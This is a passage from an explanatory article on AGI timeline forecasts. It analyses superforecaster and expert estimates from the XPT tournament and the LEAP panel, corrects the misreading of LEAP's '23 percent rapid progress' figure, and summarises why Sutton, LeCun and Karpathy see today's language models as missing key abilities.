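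So the superforecasters' answers imply something like 4 to 7 percent by 2036. Ten years from the tournament itself is 2032, and for that year the two assumptions give about 2 and 3 percent, well below the median ten-year answer of 10 percent for HLMI in AI Impacts' 2023 survey. (Each XPT figure is also a median taken separately for its year, so the curve through them may not belong to any one forecaster.)

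The superforecasters gave human-level AI a 1 percent chance of arriving by 2030, which is lower than their median date would suggest. Henshall puts that date at 2070, and assuming a constant yearly chance between 2050 and 2100 gives the same year. With a 2070 median, a constant yearly chance from 2022 would imply 11 percent by 2030, and a yearly chance that rises in proportion to the time since 2022 would imply 2 percent.

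### Other figures from the same people

A second question in the tournament replaced the judge with a checklist. Participants forecast when a single "advanced AI" system would do four things:

- pass a two-hour Turing test in which the questioner tries to expose it,
- answer questions well across many fields,
- solve programming problems at the level of a job interview,
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* in no more than 100 hours of play.

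The superforecasters' median date was 2060, and the experts' was 2046. Participants also gave the dates by which they were 5 and 95 percent sure. The superforecasters' median dates were 2035 and 2120, and the experts' median date for 5 percent was 2029. The 2035 date deserves more attention than it gets because it comes from a near-term probability that forecasters stated directly, so it requires no curve-fitting. It corresponds to a 5 percent chance within about thirteen years, in line with the 4 to 7 percent implied for AGI by 2036.

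A system could satisfy every item on the checklist and still be unable to run a project for a month. Two teams also pointed out that a far better system could fail to meet the checklist because its laboratory never tested it on an old video game. The superforecasters expected advanced AI about ten years sooner than AGI as judged by Bostrom, so they seem to have regarded it as somewhat easier.

The often-quoted 3 percent for 2030 is the output of a model rather than a direct forecast. The researcher Ajeya Cotra built the model in 2020 to estimate when developers could afford enough computing power to train transformative AI, meaning software with at least as much effect on the world as the Industrial Revolution. The Forecasting Research Institute replaced some of Cotra's inputs with the superforecasters' medians and kept her estimates of how much computing power such a system would need. With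 these inputs, the model gave probabilities of about 3 percent by 2030, 20 percent by 2050 and 61 percent by 2100, compared with about 8, 46 and 78 percent with Cotra's own inputs.

No superforecaster gave that 3 percent figure, and it depends on Cotra's requirements, which many of them might reject. It is also only the chance that enough computing power will be affordable. Cotra warned that her model would overstate the near-term probability of transformative AI, because transformative AI also requires data, testing and regulatory approval. If her requirements are right, the superforecasters' probability of transformative AI by 2030 should have been below 3 percent.

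Participants expected AGI much later when the organizers asked about it directly. In the survey after the tournament, the median forecast among 78 superforecasters was a 13 percent chance of AGI by 2070, whereas the Bostrom question implies about 50 percent by then. The 59 experts who answered the survey gave a median of 25 percent. The survey defined AGI as cheap AI that fully substitutes for human labor, or an economic transformation on that scale. If the yearly chance is constant, 13 percent by 2070 implies 4 percent by 2036. If the yearly chance rises steadily, it implies about 1 percent.

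Part of the gap must come from the definition, since Bostrom could recognize AGI in a laboratory long before it was cheap enough to replace everyone. Some may also come from differences in who answered, since at most 31 of the 78 superforecasters in the survey had also answered the Bostrom question, and the others may have been more doubtful. The survey also did not pay for accuracy or involve discussion.

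Some of the answers are inconsistent under any definition. The superforecasters' median probability that world output would grow by more than 15 percent in a single year was 3.8 percent by 2070 but 3 percent by 2100, even though the later deadline includes the earlier period. About 26 percent of them gave AGI at least an even chance by 2070, yet about 38 percent agreed that it would arise within 50 years, a deadline only two years later. Given inconsistencies this large, the difference between 1 percent and 3 percent for 2030 can't mean much. The answers suggest that the typical superforecaster thought early AGI very unlikely, but they aren't reliable enough to support a more exact estimate.

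### Why their figures were low

The team rationales that Hadshar summarizes contain few arguments that AGI is impossible. Several teams doubted that larger models would be enough and expected the field to need one or more breakthroughs, whose timing is hard to predict. They thought it would be harder to combine many abilities in one system than to achieve each one separately. One team observed that most human behavior has never been digitized, so there is no data on it to train on. Others expected companies' budgets to limit the growth in spending on training, or thought that war or new laws could slow the work.

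Participants who forecast early dates for AGI replied that scaling might continue to work, that progress had repeatedly been faster than predicted, and that people who had studied the question longest tended to expect AGI sooner. One team thought its members differed mainly because some projected from the past year or two, while others considered about 75 years of failed optimistic predictions about AI.

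In an account that Alexander quotes, Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, said that many of his colleagues suspected the advances of 2022 were another round of hype. They remembered technologies such as the internet, which had done less for economic growth than enthusiasts predicted. McCluskey thought that a person who followed AI through headlines would naturally see 75 years of exaggeration, but that the industry had recently switched to understating its progress.

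Superforecasters are accurate on ordinary questions in large part because they start from how often similar predictions have failed, but this works less well for human-level AI. The record of failed predictions would have looked the same in 2022 whether or not that year's systems were a real departure from earlier ones. It therefore justifies a low starting probability but doesn't help a forecaster judge when to abandon it. That requires looking closely at the systems, and McCluskey says he couldn't get the other forecasters to do so.

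### Complaints about effort, and the organizers' reply

Several participants criticized the tournament. McCluskey felt that 59 questions spread the discussion too thinly, since the organizers asked people to concentrate on at least 15 and encouraged them to cover more. He met no one with substantial expertise in machine learning. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023), one participant recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single initial forecast and often waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time the participant had forgotten the subject. The team had about a dozen members, mostly with anonymous usernames. Another participant doubted that comment threads were a good way to settle such complicated disagreements and had wanted to set up calls.

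Participants also complained about the quality of the answers. One recalled forecasters who gave an event a higher probability by 2030 than by 2050, and one who estimated that fewer than 100 people would ever live in the future. Another participant believed the organizers had mistakenly counted them as a superforecaster, and said only about a third of their group joined the discussion.

If three of the 31 superforecasters gave absurd answers, the median would move by only a place or two in the ranking, and their figure for 2030 would probably still be close to 1 percent. Using the median would not correct the result if a large share of the group answered carelessly or relied on the same stock impression of AI as hype. The expert figures have an additional weakness, because 51 percent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters. About 42 percent of the experts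 had also attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about advanced AI is common, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. Differences in recruitment, as well as in knowledge, may therefore help explain the gap between the two groups.

Karger defended the project in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Before the tournament, he said, people relied on scattered personal estimates with incompatible definitions. The XPT gave all participants the same detailed definitions and recorded the reasoning behind their forecasts. He accepted that superforecasters and experts might both be wrong, but thought policymakers already rely on unstated forecasts and are better off with explicit ones they can dispute.

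Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) are cautious about the forecasts in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the peer-reviewed account of the tournament. Four months of discussion barely changed the views of either the superforecasters or the experts. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when the risk of being embarrassed by the outcome is remote, and they acknowledge that even skilled forecasters have limits with unprecedented events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall on the 38 shorter-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

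### The skeptics and the concerned in 2023

In April and May 2023, after the release of GPT-4, the institute tried again with fewer people and more time. Rosenberg and colleagues brought together 11 "AI skeptics" (nine superforecasters and two experts) and 11 experts concerned about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and others in the effective altruism community had recommended the concerned group. For eight weeks the participants read, argued online and on video calls, and looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

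This largely answers the complaint about effort. By the end, members of each group could summarize the other's arguments well but still disagreed. The skeptics' median chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, while the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. An existential catastrophe here meant human extinction or a collapse from which civilization would not recover for at least a million years. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that he saw no evidence that 1,000 hours would have produced agreement.

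The skeptics gave powerful AI a 90 percent chance of arriving by 2100, close to the concerned group's 88 percent. Powerful AI meant AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95 percent of economically relevant domains. This definition leaves out physical work but otherwise comes close to human-level AI or goes beyond it.

Dividing one forecast by the other shows how little of the dispute was about arrival. If an AI catastrophe requires powerful AI, the chance of catastrophe once powerful AI exists is roughly

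$$\frac{0.12\%}{90\%}\approx 0.13\%\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{20\%}{88\%}\approx 23\%$$

for the skeptics and the concerned group respectively. (These are ratios of group medians, so they are only approximate.) Giving the skeptics the concerned group's arrival forecast would leave their risk estimate at 0.12 percent. The XPT had pointed the same way. Its superforecasters gave a median 0.38 percent chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and when the organizers asked them to assume AGI by 2070, this rose only to 1 percent. Even so, both groups in the tournament put AI at or near the top when allocating extra resources to reducing risks.

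The two groups disagreed more about the timing of what happens after AI passes human level. The skeptics' median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, and the concerned group's was 2045. Some skeptics thought that AI would need strong physical abilities as well as cognitive ones to do severe harm, or expected that a long tail of tasks would continue to need people. The skeptics generally assumed that the world changes slowly. The groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The skeptics' median was 30 percent and the concerned group's was 40 percent for a set of severe outcomes that included extinction, the loss of half the population and a collapse in well-being.

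Forecasters who agree about 2100 may still disagree about the 2030s. If the skeptics' 90 percent by 2100 came from a constant yearly chance starting in 2023, it would imply 19 percent by 2030 and 32 percent by 2036. If the yearly chance instead rose in proportion to the time since 2023, it would imply about 2 percent by 2030 and 6 percent by 2036. Six months earlier, superforecasters had given AGI a 1 percent chance by 2030, which is close only to the second estimate for that year.

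## Expert and superforecaster panels since 2025

In spring 2026, the median superforecaster on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) gave AGI an 80 percent chance of arriving before 2100, with a median date of 2047 if it does arrive. Those answers imply a chance of about 11 to 22 percent by 2036, compared with the 4 to 7 percent implied by the 2022 tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed LEAP every month since June 2025. Because the panelists stay the same, it can repeat a question to see whether they have changed their minds.

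### Who is on the panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel and its first three surveys, or "waves". The panel had 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 AI policy specialists. The institute also surveys 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public, and weights the public's answers to match the national population.

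AI Impacts invites anyone who has published at certain research venues, but the Forecasting Research Institute sought prominent experts whom policymakers would likely consult. As a result, more than half of LEAP's experts are economists or policy specialists. Most of the superforecasters had finished in the top 2 percent in at least one year of a US intelligence agency's forecasting competition, and the rest had been highly accurate on a public forecasting site.

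On many questions, each panelist gives the values they think the outcome has a 25, 50 and 75 percent chance of falling below. The institute then compares the median answers of the three groups. In the first three waves, experts and superforecasters mostly agreed, and where they differed, the experts tended to expect more progress. The public expected less progress than the experts on most questions.

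Murphy and colleagues found no systematic differences between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, so the skeptics on this panel don't come mainly from one profession. Individual experts still disagreed a great deal, and their disagreement accounted for 51 percent of the total variation in the forecasts. Each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the rest.

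The typical expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, while the median skeptic in the institute's 2023 project spent 80 hours on a single disagreement. LEAP is better suited to showing what well-informed people think at a given time than what they would conclude after long study.

### The AGI question of April and May 2026

The institute asked about AGI in the eighth wave, between April 20 and May 11, 2026. Panelists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panelists will agree that AGI exists. They then assumed that this happens and forecast the year. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), AGI here means a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

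- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 percent of the economically useful non-physical tasks. The standard is how well people did the work in 2025.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labor.

This definition is demanding, though not about cost or physical work. It would allow the radiology system imagined earlier to cost twice as much as a radiologist and be unable to take a tissue sample. But that system reads scans only as well as a good radiologist, and it would have to beat nine radiologists out of ten. It would also have to do this well in law, accounting and every other desk job, because failure in a single occupation is enough to rule out AGI.

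(A footnote to the same post defines AGI differently, as a commercial system that outperforms the top human on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. This is stricter about the human to beat, but it has no cost limit and allows some failures.)

As in 2022, when Nick Bostrom was the judge, the forecasts cover both the arrival of AGI and people's willingness to recognize it. A majority vote depends less on one person's opinions. But the institute planned LEAP to last three years, so anyone forecasting for 2050 has to imagine how such a panel would vote by then.

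| | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of AGI before 2100 | 80% | 80% |
| If it arrives, 25 percent date | 2039 | — |
| If it arrives, median date | 2050 | 2047 |
| If it arrives, 75 percent date | 2065 | — |

These dates assume that AGI arrives this century. Multiplying each conditional figure by the 80 percent chance that it does gives an overall chance of 20 percent by 2039, 40 percent by 2050 and 60 percent by 2065. The experts' overall chance therefore reaches 50 percent in about 2057 rather than 2050.

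AI Impacts' 2024 survey has a median date of 2042 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), about 15 years earlier than LEAP's median. Going by the definitions alone, HLMI should come later, since it includes physical tasks and has to be cheaper than human workers. The difference probably comes from who answered, how each survey asked its questions, and how each combined the answers, since AI Impacts averages fitted curves while LEAP reports medians.

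### What the dates imply for 2036

The institute's summary of the wave has no probability for 2030 or 2035, so the short-horizon figures have to be derived. Starting from 40 percent by 2050, a constant yearly chance from 2026 gives

$$1-0.6^{10/24}\approx 0.19,$$

or 19 percent by 2036. A rising yearly chance gives 8 to 9 percent.

The experts' 25 percent date narrows this range considerably, because 2039 is only three years after 2036.

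| Starting point | By 2036, constant yearly chance | By 2036, rising yearly chance |
|---|---|---|
| 40% by 2050 | 19% | 8–9% |
| 20% by 2039 | 16% | 12% |

The three conditional dates also show which assumption is closer to the experts' view. Suppose that AGI arrives eventually, and that the chance of still waiting for it $t$ years after 2026 is

$$0.75^{(t/13)^k}.$$

This curve has the same form as the one for the 2022 superforecasters. A $k$ of 1 gives a constant yearly chance of arrival and a $k$ of 2 a steadily rising one. A $k$ of about 1.43 fits the experts' answers for both later dates, 2050 and 2065, almost exactly, so their answers are roughly midway between the two assumptions. With this $k$, the chance of arrival by 2036 is 18 percent if AGI ever arrives and about 14 percent overall.

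By 2030 the same curve gives about 4 percent, and the two simpler assumptions give 2 and 7 percent. The probability reaches 10 percent between 2032 and 2035, depending on the assumption. Murphy and colleagues note that leaders of the main AI companies expect human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. The median LEAP expert seems to consider that possible but very unlikely, at least under this definition.

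The only superforecaster figure to work from is 40 percent by 2047. That implies 22 percent by 2036 if the yearly chance is constant and 11 percent if it rises. If the superforecasters' curve has the same shape as the experts', the 2036 figure is about 17 percent.

### Why a product of medians is nobody's forecast

Each of these figures comes from multiplying one group median by a number taken from another. The panelist who gave the median answer on whether AGI will arrive may not have given the median answer on when. An example with three imaginary panelists shows how far off the product can be.

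| | AGI before 2100 | By 2050, if it arrives | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farah | 95% | 20% | 19% |
| Gil | 80% | 90% | 72% |
| Hana | 30% | 50% | 15% |
| **Median** | **80%** | **50%** | **19%** |

Multiplying the first two medians gives 40 percent. None of the three believes that figure, which is more than twice the median of their actual forecasts for 2050.

A 14 percent chance of AGI by 2036 is a reasonable estimate of the expert panel's median, though no one on the panel gave that figure. It is the product of two medians, and it would be exactly right if the experts most confident that AGI will arrive also expected it soonest, because someone in the middle would then hold both medians. This is probably close to true on a real panel, since most reasons to doubt that AGI will come this century are also reasons to expect a long wait.

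The panel's median also doesn't represent its skeptics, whose answers on AGI could be much lower. When the institute asked in 2025 whether AI would by 2040 solve or substantially help to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics, a quarter of the experts gave more than 81 percent and another quarter gave less than 30 percent. Group medians can also leave out the qualifications that forecasters attach to their answers. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) criticizes the institute's summary of an earlier wave on similar grounds.

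### Twenty-three percent for "rapid" progress

A more widely quoted LEAP figure comes from the first wave, in the summer of 2025. Panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. The descriptions covered what AI could do, whether or not people had adopted it.

In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant that can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. It can also plan a family vacation, but it rarely solves hard scientific problems. The rapid scenario would meet almost any definition of human-level AI, and probably go well beyond it. In that scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, outcompetes any human software engineer, finds new cures for cancer and does years of research in days or weeks.

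In the November 2025 version of their paper, Murphy and colleagues reported that the average expert gave a 23 percent chance that the world would most closely mirror the rapid scenario and a 28 percent chance that it would most closely mirror the slow one. That left about 49 percent for the moderate scenario. Many readers took the 23 percent to mean that experts saw nearly a one-in-four chance of something like AGI by 2030.

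Critics objected that panelists had to choose the closest of three descriptions, with no option for "none of these". A world in which AI writes excellent software but cures no diseases might still be closer to "rapid" than to "moderate". Anyone who expected AI to stall in 2025 had to choose "slow", although that scenario already includes considerable progress. Some critics thought the slow scenario came close to describing AGI, while some panelists thought AI had already reached it.

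The other, more serious problem was that the institute had asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030, not how probable each scenario was. The two numbers can be very different. For example, a candidate whom pollsters expect to get 55 percent of the vote may have a 90 percent chance of winning.

Suppose a panelist gives a 10 percent chance to a world so transformed that everyone votes "rapid". Otherwise she expects a muddled world in which 15 percent of the panel votes that way. The share she should expect on average is

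$$0.10\times 100\%+0.90\times 15\%=23.5\%.$$

Her answer is about 23 percent, although she gives the clear-cut rapid scenario only a 10 percent probability. A panelist who was certain that progress would be moderate, but expected 23 percent of the panel to exaggerate it, could give the same answer.

An average vote share limits the probability that most of the panel chooses "rapid". If "rapid" got exactly half the votes in some futures and none in the others, an average share of 23 percent would require the first group of futures to have a 46 percent chance. With larger majorities, that chance would be lower. So even if every panelist reported an average, the answers are consistent with any probability from zero to 46 percent. The question didn't tell panelists to report an average, and some may have given the share they thought most likely, or their own probability of the scenario.

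The institute asked in this way because nobody can objectively measure which scenario has come about, but it can count votes in 2030 and reward accurate forecasts. One of the researchers at first defended describing the results as probabilities, as long as the words "best matching" were added. The institute later changed the report and its announcement to state that the average expert thinks 23 percent of LEAP panelists will say the world most closely mirrors the rapid scenario. Copies of the original paper with the "23% chance" are still in circulation.

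The 2026 AGI question also depends on a vote, but it avoids this mistake because panelists gave the probability that more than half the panel will agree. Their answers give the critics some support. A world that fully matched the rapid scenario would probably contain AGI in the 2026 sense, and the experts' median answers imply only about a 4 percent chance of such AGI by 2030. Part of the gap between 4 and 23 percent could exist even if the 23 percent were a probability, since it is a mean rather than a median. Still, citing 23 percent as evidence that skeptical experts take AGI by 2030 seriously would be risky.

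The institute has kept the scenarios but now uses them as assumptions. In the ninth wave, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 10 percent chance that an AI-related catastrophe will kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if AI progress by 2030 is rapid, and a 2 percent chance if it is slow. The tenth wave, in June and July 2026, covered the benefits of AI. The institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that, if progress by 2030 is rapid, the median expert expects advanced economies to grow 5 percent in 2050, with a one-in-ten chance of at least 10 percent. Their growth has averaged about 2 percent a year for two decades.

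Five percent would be very high by recent standards but modest for a world that has had AI better than the best humans for twenty years. Skeptics in the institute's 2023 project also expected powerful AI this century but doubted that it would change the world quickly.

### A pilot survey on the pace of AI progress

In August 2025, METR, a research group that measures how well AI systems can work on their own, published a survey it ran with the institute. The participants were 10 superforecasters and 8 people with experience in AI research or in forecasting AI progress. They estimated the chance that AI progress would triple in speed before 2029, for example because AI systems had taken over much of AI research.

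The survey measured progress by effective compute, which combines larger computers with better methods. If a new model uses twice as much computing power as an old one, and better methods have halved the computing power needed for a given result, effective compute has grown fourfold. The pace would triple if effective compute grew by the same factor in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. If it had been growing tenfold a year, it would have to grow a thousandfold a year, not thirtyfold.

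The experts' median was 20 percent and the superforecasters' was 8 percent. When participants assumed that AI had become better than human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects, the experts' median rose only to 20.5 percent, but the superforecasters' rose to 18 percent. METR concludes that seeing this ability would resolve most of the disagreement about acceleration.

The superforecasters therefore seem to have doubted mainly that AI would soon be able to do such projects. A forecaster whose estimates matched both medians could give that ability at most a 44 percent chance (8 divided by 18), and less if she thought the pace might also triple without it.

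The experts generally took a tripling to imply AGI, but the superforecasters disagreed among themselves about this, so the 8 percent chance of a tripling can't be read as a chance of AGI. The superforecasters gave less than a 0.5 percent chance to each of four extreme events, including a disaster on the scale of COVID and a doubling of world energy use in a year, while the experts' medians were above 18 percent for all four. The gap remained when they assumed a tripling or even a tenfold acceleration. METR calls the results only suggestive, because the sample was tiny, the experts were not typical of AI researchers, and answers to several questions differed by several orders of magnitude.

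*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a later paper by Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), estimates what it would take for AI progress to speed up by itself, without more researchers or computing power. By their rough calculation, each additional point on an index of AI capability would have to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They estimate that the gain per point has been about 9 percent since coding agents appeared, but think it has been increasing. This doesn't answer the pilot's question, because companies could also speed up progress by spending more.

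### Superforecasters in 2022 and 2026

The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave AGI a median 1 percent chance of arriving by 2030 and 20.5 percent by 2050. The 2026 superforecasters' medians imply a 40 percent chance by 2047. The two groups' estimates for 2100 are closer, at about 75 and 80 percent respectively.

The comparison is loose because the members differ, and because Bostrom's opinion and a majority vote on a written definition are different tests. If the stricter wording of 2026 made people more cautious, their expectations changed more than the figures suggest. They changed less if Bostrom would have been harder to convince than a panel majority.

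Better evidence of changing views comes from a question LEAP asked the same people twice. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, panelists estimated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06.

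The superforecasters moved about twice as far as the experts, which removed most of the gap between them. Todd (2026) argues in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the superforecasters had underestimated recent progress more than the experts had, which would have given them more reason to move. Even so, 74 percent of all participants ended within one level of their earlier forecast.

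In 2022 the superforecasters were much more skeptical than the experts in the same tournament, but by 2026 their median date was three years earlier than the experts'. Some of this reversal comes from a change in who counts as an expert, since many of the 2022 experts belonged to a community already concerned about advanced AI, whereas LEAP recruited widely among economists and policy specialists. Even so, superforecasters are no longer reliably more skeptical about AGI than the experts on the same panel.

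## Critics of large language models who expect human-level AI within about a decade

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, thinks LLMs are a dead end. But in July 2026 he put the chance of the scientific breakthrough he thinks human-level AI requires at 10 percent by 2030 and 50 percent by 2040. Those figures imply about 37 percent by 2036, more than double the 14 percent implied by the median LEAP expert's answers.

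Yann LeCun, Andrej Karpathy and François Chollet also think today's LLMs lack something essential, and each has said human-level AI is about a decade away or less. Gary Marcus shares many of their objections but has been vaguer about the date. Sutton gives probabilities, while the others have given ranges, single years or passing remarks.

### Richard Sutton and learning from experience

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error, rewarding it when it does well. Sutton and Andrew Barto received the 2024 Turing Award, computing's highest honor, for laying the field's foundations.

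Sutton's *Creating Human-level AI* gives human-level AI a 25 percent chance by 2030, a 50 percent chance by 2040 and a 10 percent chance of never arriving. The slides are undated, but their charts run to about 2014, and the forecast predates ChatGPT. Sutton defines human-level AI as the point when people understand intelligence "well enough to design and create beings as intelligent as ourselves". A machine that did every job might therefore not count if its makers couldn't explain why it worked. The 10 percent allows for humanity destroying itself first, so his other figures already include the chance that human-level AI doesn't arrive.

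Sutton gave the same odds in March 2025, when he won the Turing Award. BetaKit's *New Turing Award winner Richard Sutton calls doomers “out of line”* reports a one in four chance of "human-like intelligence" by 2030 and a 50/50 chance by 2040, as computing power becomes cheaper. He dislikes the term AGI and prefers "full intelligence".

Repeating those odds ten years later is a more optimistic forecast. A 25 percent chance spread evenly over the 16 years from 2015 to 2030 is just under 2 percent a year, but over the less than six years that remained in March 2025, it is about 5 percent a year. Either Sutton thought progress had made early arrival more likely, or he hadn't recalculated the odds.

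Sutton gave the latest version of his forecast at a conference in Shanghai on July 19, 2026. According to a Chinese news report, *When will the ChatGPT moment of the "era of experience" arrive?* (Jin, 2026), his "standard forecast" is a 10 percent chance that people will understand intelligence at a deep level by 2030 and a 50 percent chance by 2040. His figure for 2030 was 25 percent in March 2025, and the passage of time alone can't explain the drop. If he had learned nothing since then except that human-level AI had not yet arrived, the figure should have fallen only to about 20 percent.

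It's possible that he has become more pessimistic about this decade. But he called the forecast his standard one, and the standard figure for 2030 had been 25 percent for years, so he, an interpreter or the reporter may have made a slip. The difference matters less for 2036. With a constant yearly chance between the end of 2030 and the end of 2040, the newer figures give

$$1-0.90\times\left(\frac{0.50}{0.90}\right)^{6/10}\approx 0.37,$$

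and the older ones give 41 percent. Sutton stated neither number.

At the same event he also gave a looser range, saying AGI might take 5, 10 or even 20 years (Hu, 2026, *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton: AI must evolve on its own, like a baby*).

Richard Sutton's main objection to LLMs is that they learn from what people have written and then stop learning. NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025) describes a video he uses to illustrate this, in which an infant crawls around a play area and examines toys, gaining knowledge that nobody wrote down. Patel, who interviewed him, writes in *Richard Sutton* that Sutton thinks LLMs can't learn on the job, so however large they become, the field will need a new architecture that can.

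Sutton's proposed architecture is OaK ("Options and Knowledge"). An OaK agent starts without human knowledge and has only its actions, its observations and a reward signal. It picks out features of its situation that matter, sets itself the problem of bringing each one about, and learns a skill for doing so, which Sutton calls an option. It then learns what usually follows from each option and plans in these large steps. In IBM's *Human-level intelligence is closer than you think*, Sutton compares this to a person walking through a city, who thinks about crossing the road and ignores the individual muscle movements. At the highest level, he wants the agent's model of the world to predict things such as whether he would be happy if he accepted a certain job.

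Hu reports that Sutton considers the OaK design complete in theory but says it can't be put into practice immediately. One known obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses old abilities as it learns new ones. In the 2026 Sequoia Capital podcast *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton calls this "totally curable" with methods his group has developed.

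The models of 2026 have not changed Richard Sutton's mind about LLMs. He told Sequoia Capital that LLMs represent roughly a quarter of intelligence, and he and his former student Khurram Javed called synthetic data, which many developers use to train them, "a big mistake". In July 2026 he left John Carmack's company Keen to build an alternative, an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses (Constantin, 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*).

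### Yann LeCun and world models

LeCun won the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks. He was Meta's chief AI scientist until he left to start AMI Labs. In October 2024, TechCrunch's *Meta’s AI chief says world models are key to ‘human-level AI’* reported that he thought human-level AI could arrive "in a decade or so" if researchers pursued world models.

His own wording was more qualified. The web page *When do experts think human-level AI will be created?* quotes him as saying, while he was still at Meta, that it "will take several years if not a decade". He added that "the distribution has a long tail", meaning that it could take much longer. This wording puts a decade at the late end of what he mainly expects, but headlines such as Digital Watch's *Human-level AI still a decade away, Meta scientist warns* presented a decade as his estimate.

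His 2026 statements sound less hopeful about the near term. At Brown University on April 1, he said that within five years researchers might, "at the very best", be convinced that they were "on a good path towards human intelligence". According to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he added that they would not have reached it by then, and that the problem was almost certainly harder than people thought, as it always had been over 70 years of AI research. He thus all but rules out human-level AI before April 2031 but gives no later date.

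Earlier in the year, someone at a summit in India asked LeCun whether superintelligence would come soon. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *LeCun Questions Superintelligence Hype* (2026) gives his answer as "Possibly not in mine", which seems to refer to his lifetime. Superintelligence is a higher bar than human-level AI, so the remark doesn't contradict a date in the 2030s for human-level AI. Capacity summarizes another 2026 interview as saying that human-level AI is not coming any time soon, but those are the outlet's words.

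In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun defines human-level AI as AI with all the capabilities of humans, perhaps exceeding them in some domains. He rejects the term AGI because he considers human intelligence specialized, noting that a $30 gadget can beat most people at chess. He says there is "no question" that machines will eventually match humans in every domain, but he gives no year in this conversation.

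He describes three limits of LLMs. The first is that LLMs are trained to predict every detail of their input. This works for text because the number of possible next words is finite, so a model can give each one a probability. It doesn't work for video, where no one knows how to assign probabilities to every possible next frame.

Second, a pure LLM has no world model. A world model predicts how an imagined action would change the present state of the world. A system with one can choose a goal and search for a sequence of actions that leads to it. For example, a household robot that has to take a plate from under a stack of glasses could predict that pulling the plate would make the glasses fall, and decide to move them first. LeCun grants that some newer systems search by generating many candidate answers and having another network pick the best. He considers this a primitive form of what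 is needed, because the search takes place among strings of words.

Third, experts have to correct LLMs by giving them good answers, and there are always more unusual questions. An LLM that seemed brilliant on familiar questions can look foolish when one of them is changed slightly.

LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. One part of the system converts its input into an abstract description that leaves out whatever can't be predicted, and another part makes predictions about that description. He compares this to placing the Sun at the center of the solar system, which makes it easy to predict the motion of planets that sometimes seem to move backward when seen from Earth. Researchers must prevent the system from describing every input in the same way, because its predictions would then always be correct but useless. LeCun also expects to need a hierarchy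 of models, with the upper levels predicting further ahead in less detail. He thinks that "a few conceptual breakthroughs" are still missing.

His criticism of the AI agents of 2026 follows from the second limit. He told the audience at Brown that almost none of these agents can predict the outcomes of their actions, which makes them a poor and possibly dangerous way to choose what to do. At Davos in January, he said that the field would never reach human-level intelligence by training LLMs or by training on text alone (Fortune, 2026).

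### Andrej Karpathy and the missing parts of an agent

In his October 2025 interview with Patel, Karpathy predicted that agents able to do the work of an employee or intern would take a decade. People often quote this as a forecast for AGI, partly because of the interview's title. When Patel asked why it wouldn't take one year or fifty, Karpathy cited his intuition after about 15 years of seeing other people's predictions turn out right or wrong. He said the problems felt "tractable" but difficult, and "if I just average it out, it just feels like a decade to me".

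He said that agents lacked enough intelligence, the ability to handle media other than text, competent use of a computer, and continual learning, by which he means the ability to remember something after being told once.

This is hard for an LLM because of how its two kinds of memory work. It keeps what it learns in training in its permanent settings, or weights, as what Karpathy calls a "hazy recollection". The text a user gives it during a conversation is more like working memory. An LLM can often give a roughly correct account of a book from its training data, but it does much better when given the relevant chapter. Patel estimated that training Meta's Llama 3 left about 0.07 bits in the weights for every token (a word or part of a word) it read, whereas its working memory grows by about 320 kilobytes per token, some 35 million times as much. An LLM loses this detailed working memory when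 the conversation ends, so it doesn't turn the day's experience into lasting skill as a good employee does.

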